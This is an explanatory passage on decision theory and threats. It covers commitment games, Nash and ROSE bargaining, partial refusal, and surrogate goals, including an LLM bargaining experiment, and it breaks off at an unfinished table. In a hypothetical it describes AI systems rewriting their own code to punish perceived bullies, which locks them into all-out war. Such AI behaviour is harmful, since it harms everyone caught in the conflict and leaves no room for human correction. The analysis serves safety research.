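These distinctions were central to a new round of argument in the summer of 2026. Bentham's Bulldog argued in a hostile essay on 29 June that decision theories are about which choices are rational, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. One respondent called this an attempt to win the argument by definition.

Another exchange concerned an employer who hires only people he predicts will not steal. A defender of FDT used the case to show how badly CDT agents would fare. Someone replied that deciding to follow FDT before the employer chooses is a mental act with good effects. If people can bind themselves in this way, a CDT agent should be free to bind itself by other means.

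A proposal posted on 8 July takes up this idea and presents FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a decision theory. It starts from ordinary blackmail, where everyone agrees that it would be good to have committed in advance to refusing. You can't foresee every such situation, so you should commit now to always doing what it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who keeps this commitment refuses to pay blackmailers, pays the driver who rescued her, and takes the left box in Bomb. She can agree with MacAskill that taking the left box is irrational and still take it out of loyalty to her earlier self.

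This removes the need to claim that a choice can alter a past prediction, or that burning to death is rational. It also presents the commitment as obviously worth making, which is less certain. Kavka's toxin puzzle casts doubt on whether a rational person can form an intention she knows she will have reason to abandon. The proposal treats this as an empirical question about human psychology, citing people who get up early because they resolved to the night before. But getting up early usually has some benefit in the morning, whereas the person in front of the bomb has nothing left to gain from keeping the commitment.

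Like any other precommitment, this one cannot change a forecast based on what you were like before you made it. According to the proposal, almost nobody has faced a predictor accurate enough for this to matter. That may be true of most people, but the system in Retro Blackmail does face such a predictor, and it pays because the researcher based his forecast on its old code.

The two approaches also disagree about a target who has made no commitment when the blackmailer's letter arrives. Under FDT, he should refuse if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If he instead decides by the effects of making a commitment, he should pay the $1,000 this time and commit to refusing only later threats.

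## When the threatener reasons in the same way

So far the threatener has only made a forecast and acted on it, while the target has chosen a policy with that forecast in mind. But a threatener can choose a policy too. If the customer expects restaurant owners to work out how he behaves, he may decide to threaten all of them, however they are likely to respond, because owners who foresee this will pay.

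### A game of policies

Suppose the customer can threaten every owner, only the owners he predicts will pay, or nobody. Each owner has a policy of paying or refusing. The customer's predictions are perfect, and he always carries out his threat if an owner refuses. The demand c is smaller than the harm D, and the cost k of carrying out a threat is above zero. The table gives the customer's gain or loss first and the owner's second.

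| Threatener's policy | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten everyone | c, −c | −k, −D |
| Threaten only predicted payers | c, −c | 0, 0 |
| Threaten no one | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two pairs of policies with opposite outcomes are Nash equilibria:

- **Threaten everyone, pay.** The target loses c, but he would lose D if he refused. The threatener gains c, and no other policy would bring him more.
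- **Threaten only predicted payers, refuse.** The target loses nothing, but he would lose c if he had a policy of paying. The threatener gains nothing, but threatening everyone would cost him k and threatening no one would bring him no more.

"Threaten no one, refuse" is also an equilibrium, and again no threat occurs. In the restaurant example, the owner loses $100 if both sides settle on the first pair listed and nothing if they settle on the other.

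The customer can make owners pay without threatening every refuser. By the refusal condition, paying is at least as good as refusing once q, the share of refusers he threatens, reaches c/D, which is one in twenty for the restaurant. In the earlier calculations q mostly measured the threatener's mistakes, but here the customer can choose it.

If the threatener's policy has no influence on the target's, threatening only targets who are predicted to pay is never worse for the threatener than threatening everyone, and it is better if there is any chance that the target will refuse. A threatener who accepts this will be selective, and the target should then refuse. But if the target works out the threatener's policy before settling his own, the threatener does better by threatening everyone, because a target who foresees that will pay. If the threatener works out the target's policy first, the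 target does better by refusing.

Logical dependence does not determine whether the threatener or the target will succeed. If the threatener's policy depends on the target's reasoning, the target should refuse. The threatener should threaten everyone if the target's policy depends on the threatener's reasoning instead. When each tries to predict the other, each one's policy depends on the other's reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no rule for resolving this circularity.

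Even two parties with identical procedures could settle on either outcome. Suppose each thinks beforehand that it is equally likely to become the threatener or the target, so it needs one policy for both roles. Threatening everyone and paying gains c half the time and loses c the other half, for an average of zero. Threatening only payers and refusing also averages zero. Threatening everyone and refusing loses (k + D)/2 on average, or $1,025 in the restaurant case. Parties who reason identically would therefore avoid a fight, but they would have no reason to prefer either of the two peaceful policies unless making a threat itself had a cost.

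### Commitments in a fixed order

When the parties commit in a known order, it is clear who gives way. In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) assume that players make unbreakable commitments one after another, each covering every situation that could arise. A commitment can depend on what later players do, as when a kidnapper promises to free a hostage for a ransom and threatens to hurt her otherwise. Harrenstein and colleagues call a set of commitments an extortion if each player has made the best one available, given the earlier commitments.

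In one of their examples, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, the column player does better with left whatever the row player does. The row player therefore picks top, and each gets 2. If the column player first commits to answering top with right and bottom with left, the row player would get 0 from top and 1 from bottom. The row player therefore picks bottom, and the column player gets 3. Carrying out the threat would reduce the column player's payoff by 2, but he never has to do it.

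Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, a player who can make such conditional commitments never does worse by committing first than by committing second. This result does not hold for three players. In their counterexample, a player in a weak position gets a payoff of 1 by going first, but gets 2 by going last and letting an ally with the same preferences make the opening threat. They also prove that every game has an extortion that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

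The policy game fits these results. If the threatener commits first, the target pays, and if the target commits first, the threatener leaves him alone. Nobody suffers the threatened harm in either case. But Harrenstein and colleagues take the order of commitment as given, and note that if the two players commit without convincing each other, both can end up badly off.

### Threats by FDT and UDT agents

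The table assumes that the threatener will carry out his threats. A CDT threatener with no program to act for him won't, because once the target refuses, he saves k by not following through. An FDT threatener considers what would happen if his decision procedure's response to a refusal were to carry out the threat, including any effect on a target who tries to predict that response.

Let a be the chance that the target pays if the threatener would carry out the threat, and b the chance that he pays if the threatener would drop it. A policy of carrying it out is worth a × c − (1 − a) × k, and a policy of dropping it is worth b × c. An FDT threatener therefore carries out the threat when

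(a − b) × c > (1 − a) × k

If owners never pay a customer who would drop the matter, b is zero. With a demand of $100 and a cost of $50, the customer should then post his story after a refusal whenever a is above one third, even though posting gains him nothing by that point. An FDT owner who refuses and accepts the loss of $2,000 reasons in the same way. For the blackmailer without her program, a would have to exceed about 99.9%, the same chance of payment that made running the program worthwhile. If the target's reply does not depend on the threatener's reasoning, a equals b, and an FDT threatener drops the matter, as a CDT threatener would. A UDT threatener makes the same comparison using the chances in his prior.

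An agent that resists threats by reasoning about policies can also make credible threats by the same reasoning. In 1984 Parfit described the two dispositions separately. If everyone could see how everyone else was disposed to act, a person could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats even at his own expense. Others could defend themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers". In Parfit's island story, the slave frees himself by becoming one, but Parfit remarks that the master had foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change. That threat would have left the slave no safe way to change.

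### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo generalises this rivalry. He uses "consequentialists" for agents that judge their options only by expected consequences and do not care whether malice created those options. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Each agent gains by committing itself before it learns what the other has committed to, which leads to what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

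Chicken is the simplest case. The first driver to throw out his steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

Which agent commits "first" here depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the other while making its own choices, and in each choice it yields to the commitments it has learned about by then. Suppose a threatener resolved thirty years ago to punish every refuser. A target who resolves today never to pay, without having considered any such threatener, has not come second. If he had discovered her resolution before deciding, he would have had a reason to pay. An agent that can predict others may even yield to a commitment that they have not made yet.

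Knowledge can therefore be a disadvantage. An agent that thinks for longer will choose its commitments more wisely, but it may also discover other agents' commitments and then have reason to yield to them. Kokotajlo describes going updateless as making many commitments at once, so there is an incentive to do it early. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Both would do better if they continued for a long time, but each is tempted to stop before the other does.

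His example of a disaster involves two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are formulas for a fair division, but they can give different answers. Years later the systems meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war. A policy of refusing threats therefore does not prevent conflict between agents that disagree about what a threat is.

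Kokotajlo considers the objection that destructive fights are rare among humans today. He answers that an AI system could commit itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. It might also have less to lose from retaliation or a bad reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not commit himself to anything.

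### Whether sound agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. He would respond to an unfair demand in a way that left the person making it no better off than if they had made a fair one, and committing earlier would not help them. He is also suspicious of any argument in which the agent with less computing power wins because it stopped thinking sooner.

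Kokotajlo agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. He worries that people will build agents that don't deserve the name, since experts asked for an account of rationality usually offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory.

Other critics object that Yudkowsky's policy works only on opponents who adjust to it. An opponent might commit to punishing anyone whose standard of fairness differed from his own, and expect them to adjust to him. He would have the same reason as Yudkowsky, since each wants his policy to shape the other's incentives. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently intelligent agents would not reward attempts to go one step further than the other side. If someone insisted on taking $9 out of $10 regardless, Yudkowsky would refuse. Refusing denies the bully his $9 but also costs the refuser $1, and whether such refusals are worthwhile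 overall again depends on the agent's prior.

Dai is less confident that the problem has a good solution even in theory. He has worked on it on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he thinks others have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to generalise that into a decision theory, even informally. He finds it plausible that the best anyone can do is to race as cleverly as possible, or to mix racing with trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't resolve the structural problem either, and had only been describing properties a solution would need.

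### Proposals for avoiding a clash

A commitment influences an opponent only if he learns of it, so one defence is to avoid learning of it. A driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold, and an opponent who knows this gains nothing by throwing out his own steering wheel. But a blindfolded driver still has to guess whether to swerve, and if each driver wrongly expects the other to be looking, both may keep going.

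Another proposal is to delay when commitments become binding. Agents would register their commitments with a trusted body, which would record the time of each. They could still withdraw during a fixed waiting period, and near its end each would submit a sealed final decision. Only the agent who registered later could make its final decision depend on the other's.

Suppose Alice registers a commitment to drive straight, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. If Bob then submits "I withdraw unless Alice does" and Alice keeps her commitment, Bob swerves and they avoid the crash that their original commitments would have made certain. Bob could still refuse to withdraw in the hope of frightening Alice, but both know that she committed first, which gives them an obvious way to avoid disaster.

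The scheme works only if agents cannot make equally convincing commitments elsewhere, which its designer regards as the hardest part. It also relies on clock time, so a register can show when Bob submitted his commitment but not whether he had already worked out what Alice would do.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI system (an ASI) would not need to rush. Its main deadline is the moment it simulates another agent and reads that agent's commitment. Before then, it can think for as long as it likes and commit, and only afterwards look at the other side. The other side can do the same, so each should choose a demand likely to be compatible with the other's, and a punishment that keeps small disagreements small.

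The essay illustrates this with two agents dividing a pie. If each commits to taking 49%, they have no conflict. If each demands 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment prompts more punishment, but the process converges, leaving each agent with 47%. Losses grow quickly as demands rise, and under the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60% would each end up with 20%.

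Within days, the essay's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent who had become immovable without foreseeing that exception. By the essay's reasoning, this would help the agent against such opponents without encouraging anyone to become one. But if agents adopt it, opponents who blindly make themselves immovable will win after all, and the race returns. The author now claims only that if two sides do race and their demands overlap slightly, a rule like the one for the pie can stop the damage from escalating.

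### Programs that read each other

Part of the difficulty is that each side has to guess the other's commitment. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Two players can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if each submits a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who substituted a program that defects would only cause the other to defect too. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this arrangement is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

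*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces comparing code with searching for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If the proofs are sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate itself, making P true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

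FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could gain by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

These results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and enough computing power to find the proofs. Versions that search only for proofs up to a certain length also work if the limit is high enough, though the computation may be impractically long. Barasz and colleagues do not claim that intelligent agents in general will cooperate.

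Being able to read each other's code does not determine which agent gives way to a threat. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. A hostile threatener could inflict D whatever the target did, so the theorem allows an equilibrium in which the target pays c as well as one in which nobody threatens him. Barasz and colleagues likewise note that in other games, natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot lead to a coordination or bargaining problem, but they do not show how to resolve it.

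Lin and colleagues have language models write and revise programs in response to an opponent's code. They report success in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative task on a grid, none of which involves a threat.

### When only one side can read the other

A threatener who predicts a target usually has more information than the target, but this does not always help in bargaining. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. The simulation is perfectly accurate, and the simulated player cannot detect it. The simulator then makes its best reply to what it has learned, so it never carries out a threat against its own interest.

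Simulation can help both players when only a lack of trust prevents cooperation. In one example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI investment assistant. If its maker cooperates, they share a profit of $50,000, but the maker could instead take everything. Without simulation, Alice refuses the service. If she can test the assistant in simulation for $7,000, then in one equilibrium the maker cheats 7% of the time, and Alice runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant. On average, she gains $16,250 and the maker gains $25,000.

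Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two people could start a successful business, and one of them would then protect his share of the profit with a password. If his partner can easily simulate how he would choose the password, she can steal his share. He foresees this and declines to join, so both miss out on the profit. The harm comes from his loss of privacy and involves no threat.

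In other games, simulation harms only the player who uses it. The simulated player knows that the simulator will adapt to whatever he chooses, so he can choose as though he were committing first. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the simulator would ordinarily get 2 and the other player 1. Free simulation creates a second equilibrium in which these payoffs are reversed, even though simulation is optional.

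They apply the same reasoning to Chicken and to a standard game about threats. Each game typically has one equilibrium that favours the simulator, one that favours the other player, and a third in which both act at random and do worse than in either of the others. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, it always does so, and only the equilibrium that favours the simulated player remains. In the policy game, a threatener in this position would threaten only targets he predicted would pay, and targets would refuse. This result assumes that the simulator always makes its best reply. A threatener who could commit to punishing refusers, whatever his simulation showed, could still make targets pay.

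## Threats, bargains and partial refusal

An agent that refused every demand backed by a consequence could not trade. A baker who keeps his loaf until someone gives him $3 has made a demand, and a hungry customer who refuses is worse off than one who pays. To resist threats and still trade, an agent has to distinguish threats from bargains. It also has to decide how to respond when a bargain is unfair.

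### Threats and offers

Robert Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem in 1969, distinguished threats from offers in another essay that year, "Coercion". He compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Roughly, a threat makes refusal worse for the target than that baseline, while an offer makes acceptance better.

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer when judged against what usually happens, but a threat when judged against how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the one the target prefers should count, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

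Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, wanted a definition for designers of agents that should resist blackmail but still negotiate. One of his examples concerns a buyer who orders a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1, green paint costs £150, and the buyer, who much prefers black, assumes that nobody would go to the expense of green. Suppose the maker then asks for another £50 and says that he will otherwise paint the car green. There are two ways to describe this:

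- **The buyer was going to get a black car.** The maker is demanding £50 and threatening a harm that would cost him £149 to carry out.
- **The buyer was going to get a car in any colour the maker liked.** The maker is selling the choice of colour for £50.

Under both descriptions, the buyer can have a black car for £150 or a green one for £100, and only the baseline differs. Armstrong makes the same point about taxes. A government can tell a shopkeeper that if he pays, the police will protect his shop, or that if he pays, the police won't smash it up.

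One commenter, Richard Kennaway, saw no difficulty in telling threats from offers. He argued that a threat leaves the target worse off than if nobody had approached him, whether or not he gives in, whereas someone who turns down an offer returns to his starting point. He thought the car buyer could reasonably presume that the car would be black. Armstrong replied that people seldom agree on the starting point, especially when they have dealt with each other for a long time. He also imagined someone who owns an object that can save a civilisation and has committed himself to rejecting any price below 99.9% of what the civilisation is worth. Its people can refuse and be no worse off than before, but they would have been much better off without that commitment.

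Another test is what the other side would have done if it had believed its proposal could not succeed. If the car maker had known the buyer would never pay extra, he would have painted the car black and saved £149. The buyer therefore gains from a reputation for refusing, which marks the demand as a threat. If a baker knew nobody would pay for bread, he wouldn't bake any, so his customers gain from a reputation for paying. The same reasoning leads an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) to refuse threats.

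The test can be hard to apply because motives are often mixed. A photographer who happens to catch an adulterous couple in the background of a picture might charge them a fee to leave it unpublished. He would have taken the picture anyway. But if he works near a hotel because fees from such couples who meet there make it profitable, he might not have been there if nobody paid.

Some hard bargaining also counts as threatening under this test. If the owner of the life-saving object had known that nobody would pay 99.9%, he would have asked for less. Buyers gain from a reputation for refusing that price, but not from one for refusing to buy at all. To know which prices to refuse, they need a view of how the two sides should divide the gains from a deal.

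### Threats and the disagreement point

In economics, the disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point. If they can pay each other and both value money in proportion to its amount, this deal splits the total gain equally. For example, if a seller values an object at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the price is $9 and each gains $4.

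In 1953, Nash extended his model to let the two sides influence the disagreement point. Each first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. They then bargain as before, with the threatened outcome as the disagreement point. They always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat, but the threats determine the terms. Nash noted that something has to compel the threatener to follow through.

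*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a simple threat to which the model applies. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she is bound to press the button when they don't agree, Nash's model gives the following result:

1. Without a deal, Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing.
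2. With a deal, they keep the full $20,000 between them, which is a gain of $10,500.
3. They split the gain equally, so each gets $5,250 more than at the disagreement point. Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250.

Bob therefore pays $4,750, far more than Alice asked for. If only one side can make a threat, the payment in this model is (D − k)/2, half the difference between the harm and the execution cost. The customer who threatens the restaurant owner with a $2,000 loss, at a cost of $50 to himself, would get $975 instead of the $100 he demanded. In mechanical blackmail, both sides would lose the same amount, so the blackmailer would get nothing.

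*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses the CoCo value, a related solution for players who can pay one another. The solution's terms depend on a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Pressing the button costs Alice $500 and Bob $10,000, which shifts that difference by $9,500 in her favour. Every extra dollar of harm she can threaten at no extra cost to herself earns her another 50 cents, which gives her a reason to look for more destructive weapons.

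### The ROSE value

The ROSE value is a newer solution meant to remove most of this incentive. The name stands for random-order surplus extraction. It averages two imaginary versions of the bargain, one in which Alice moves first and one in which Bob does. The player who moves first assumes that the other will respond in his own best interest, and pays him just enough to respond in the way that gives the largest total instead. With two players who can pay each other, Alice's ROSE value is

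½ × T + ½ × (X_A − X_B)

T is the largest total Alice and Bob can reach together. X_A is the most Alice could keep by moving first. For each of her possible acts, we calculate the largest total the two could still reach after it, minus the most Bob could then get for himself, and X_A is the highest result. X_B is the same figure for Bob.

In the button case, T is $20,000. If Alice leaves the button alone, Bob has $10,000 of that total, which leaves her $10,000. If she presses it, the total is $9,500 and Bob has nothing, which leaves her $9,500. X_A is the larger amount, $10,000. Pressing the button would reduce what Alice has to leave for Bob by $10,000, but it would reduce the total by $10,500. X_B is also $10,000, because the most Alice could get for herself is the $10,000 she already has. Her ROSE value is therefore $10,000, so Bob pays nothing.

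If Alice would enjoy pressing the button as much as gaining $500, Bob pays her $500 under the ROSE value, just enough to compensate her for not pressing it. In Nash's model, he would pay $5,250.

The protection covers only threats that reduce the target's payoff whatever he does. Suppose Alice can instead set a program that presses the button, which again costs her $500, only if Bob fails to send her $1,000. Once the program is running, Bob does best by paying and keeping $9,000. X_A rises to $11,000 while X_B stays at $10,000, so Alice's ROSE value is $10,500 and Bob pays $500. If the program demanded $9,000, he would pay $4,500.

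The payment is half the demand, and a larger threatened harm doesn't increase it. The ROSE value therefore weakens the incentive to build more destructive weapons but still rewards conditional threats. In mechanical blackmail, it gives the blackmailer $500, whereas Nash's model gave her nothing.

The ROSE value can also give honest sellers almost nothing. A baker who has already made a loaf, and has no use for it, can only hand it over or throw it away. Since he gets nothing either way, the customer owes him almost nothing. A customer who knows this in advance can agree to a price before he starts baking. If the ingredients cost $1, she has to promise him slightly more than that to make baking worthwhile. If neither side can act without the other's agreement, however, the object worth $5 to its seller and $13 to its buyer still sells for $9. The ROSE value therefore depends on what the agent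 takes each side's options to be, just as the distinction between threats and offers depends on the baseline.

### Giving in some of the time

An agent with a view of what is fair still has to decide what to do when someone demands more. Always giving in encourages such demands, but an agent that always refuses gets nothing from the bargain whenever the other side won't move, including when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair.

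Yudkowsky's solution is to give in just rarely enough that the demand doesn't pay. Let F be what the other side would get from a fair deal, G what it gets if the agent gives in to its demand, and R what it gets if the agent refuses. The agent should give in with a probability slightly below

(F − R)/(G − R)

At exactly this probability, the other side would expect the same payoff from the unfair demand as from a fair deal, and at a slightly lower probability it would expect more from the fair deal.

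Suppose someone proposes a way to divide $10 with you, and neither of you gets anything if you reject it. A fair share is $5. If he offers you $4 and keeps $6, you should accept with a probability just under 5/6. His average is then just under 6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to offer you half. You get about $3.33 on average, whereas rejecting every unfair offer would get you nothing. If he offers only $1, you should accept with a probability just under 5/9.

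The same method works in a game of Chicken with these payoffs.

| | Other driver keeps going | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You keep going | −100 each | 5 for you, −1 for the other driver |
| You swerve | −1 for you, 5 for the other driver | 0 each |

The two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. If the other driver instead commits to keeping going, the formula gives (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97.1%, so you swerve 97% of the time. His average is then 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 he could have had from the coin toss.

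Your own average payoff is 0.97 × (−1) − 0.03 × 100 = −3.97. Always swerving would give you −1, and never swerving would give you −100. Partial refusal therefore leaves you almost 3 worse off than always swerving, and you gain something in return only if it makes other drivers less likely to commit themselves in this way.

If the threatener gets nothing by leaving the target alone, F is 0. G is the demand c, and R is −k, where k is the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat. The target should then pay with a probability slightly below k/(c + k). This limit is about 99.9% for the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail and one third for the restaurant customer.

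| | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail target always pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Blackmail target pays 99.8% of the time | −$1,002 | $2,998 |
| Blackmail target always refuses | −$1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Restaurant owner always pays | $100 | $100 |
| Restaurant owner pays 30% of the time | −$5 | $1,430 |
| Restaurant owner always refuses | −$50 | $2,000 |

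Partial refusal costs the target little in the blackmail case because the threatener has so much to lose. If she threatens everyone who would certainly pay, paying 99.8% of the time is better than always paying as long as she threatens fewer than about one in three of the people who do so. Complete refusal is better than always paying only if she threatens fewer than one in a thousand complete refusers. In practice, she will probably threaten partial refusers more often than complete refusers, because a small error in her forecast could make the threat look profitable. Paying only 99% of the time leaves more room for error in her forecast, but it raises the target's average loss if threatened to $10,990.

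The restaurant owner gains much less from partial refusal. His customer risks only $50, so the owner has to refuse at least two-thirds of the time, which is nearly as costly as always refusing. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener nothing, only complete refusal removes the profit from making it. If the threatener would enjoy carrying it out, no policy of refusal will stop him.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would accept the $4 and swerve every time if it faced a final demand that nobody else would hear of, unless it had bound itself beforehand. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) could keep to these probabilities without binding itself. The threatener must also be unable to foresee the result of the random draw. Otherwise, she can choose to threaten the target only when the result will be that he pays.

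To do this calculation, the agent must know the other side's payoffs. A restaurant owner who believed that posting the story would cost his customer $500 would conclude that he could safely pay up to 83% of the time. If the true cost were $50, paying that often would earn the customer an average of $74.50 per threat. An owner who knows nothing about the customer's costs can be sure the threat is unprofitable only if he refuses every time. The other side must also know the agent's policy for it to deter them.

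The agent also needs a standard of fairness, and the other side may have a different one. Suppose you think an equal split of $10 is fair, and the proposer sincerely thinks he deserves $6. He offers you $4, and you accept with a probability of nearly 5/6. On average, he gets about $5 and you get about $3.33, so your disagreement wastes about $1.67. Yudkowsky presents the method in a story in which children divide sweets, sometimes after a puzzle that required more work from one child than the other. The children understand that a rejection isn't a punishment, since everyone follows the same rule, and their ideas of a fair split gradually converge.

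This assumes that threateners respond to incentives. A driver who would keep going whatever your policy will crash into you 3% of the time, and you gain nothing in return. Some supporters of the method would still treat him like any other driver. They argue that ignoring why a driver is committed gives people less reason to make themselves or their machines immovable. But that helps only if someone made him that way after considering how others would respond.

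A threatener with other targets may profit from carrying out a threat. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes someone extorting 20 people. If one of them resists, the extorter can carry out the threat against him to frighten the other 19 into paying. With the restaurant customer's figures, he would spend $50 on posting one story and collect $1,900. A target who refuses even some of the time gives the extorter this opportunity.

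If a negotiator carries out threats to destroy deals when he doesn't get his way, people will avoid doing business with him. When many extorters face a single target, only the target has a reputation to protect, because the extorters have nobody else to impress by carrying out their threats.

### Giving the threatener something else to threaten

Under any policy of refusal, the target sometimes suffers the threatened harm. A surrogate goal is a way to reduce that harm. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, trace the idea to a 2017 proposal by Tobias Baumann. In their example, Bob delegates some decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her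 own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the restaurant owner uses an agent that pays 70% of the time and responds the same way when the customer threatens to burn $50. Burning the money costs the customer as much as posting the false story.

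| | Customer's average gain | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer threatens to post the story | $55 | $670 |
| Customer threatens to burn $50 | $55 | $70 |

The customer gains the same from either threat, so he might still threaten to post the story. The owner could make his agent slightly less willing to pay in response to that threat. If the agent paid 69% of the time, the customer's average gain from it would fall to $53.50, and he would do better to threaten to burn the money. But a customer who had never heard of surrogate goals would still threaten to post the story, and the owner's average loss would rise by $19.

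A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines this as a change to agents' bargaining strategies that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the simplest surrogate-goal case, though, the threatener is neither better nor worse off. The owner doesn't have to work out whether the customer is likely to threaten him or what payment would be fair, because the change leaves the customer's prospects as they were. A policy of never paying would take away the customer's profit, so he would have a reason to resist it.

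The owner can give the agent a surrogate goal without rejecting CDT, because doing so before any threat arrives causes the customer to choose a less harmful threat. The agent can also follow CDT after receiving the threat. It cares about the burning of the money for its own sake, so it weighs that loss against the demand as it would any other harm, and it never has to choose an act that it expects to have worse effects.

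Like other precommitments, a surrogate goal works only if the threatener learns of it in time and believes that the agent has it. The threatener must also stand to lose as much by carrying out one threat as the other. If posting a false story risks a lawsuit and burning money does not, treating the two alike makes threatening less risky. A surrogate goal also doesn't reduce what the target loses by giving in. It can still help an agent that follows FDT, since even a policy of refusal leaves that agent exposed to threateners who misjudge it.

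### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to agents built on large language models. Their April 2026 paper uses 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers checked and corrected by hand. Each scenario includes an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money.

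Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Single prompt:** the instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Three steps:** the model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** this works in the same way, but the researchers train the model on examples of the rewriting step.
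- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers train the model to answer threats to burn money as it already answers ordinary threats.

The separate conversations matter because a model told that the threat is only to burn money may be less likely to pay. In the last step, the model is given only an ordinary threat.

In early trials, some untrained models never gave in to threats. This would have made the test trivial, because they would have treated both kinds of threat alike. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the replies more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats.

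They then asked each model for 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often it gave in. The main measure was the squared difference between a model's chance of giving in to an ordinary threat before the change and its chance of giving in to the matching threat to burn money afterward. A mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

To check for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody makes a threat but the agent can stop money from burning. An agent with a surrogate goal should act in these as it did before it had the goal. The table combines the two versions of the three-step method, which gave broadly similar results.

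| Method | Treats both kinds of threat alike | Change in choices when nobody makes a threat | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
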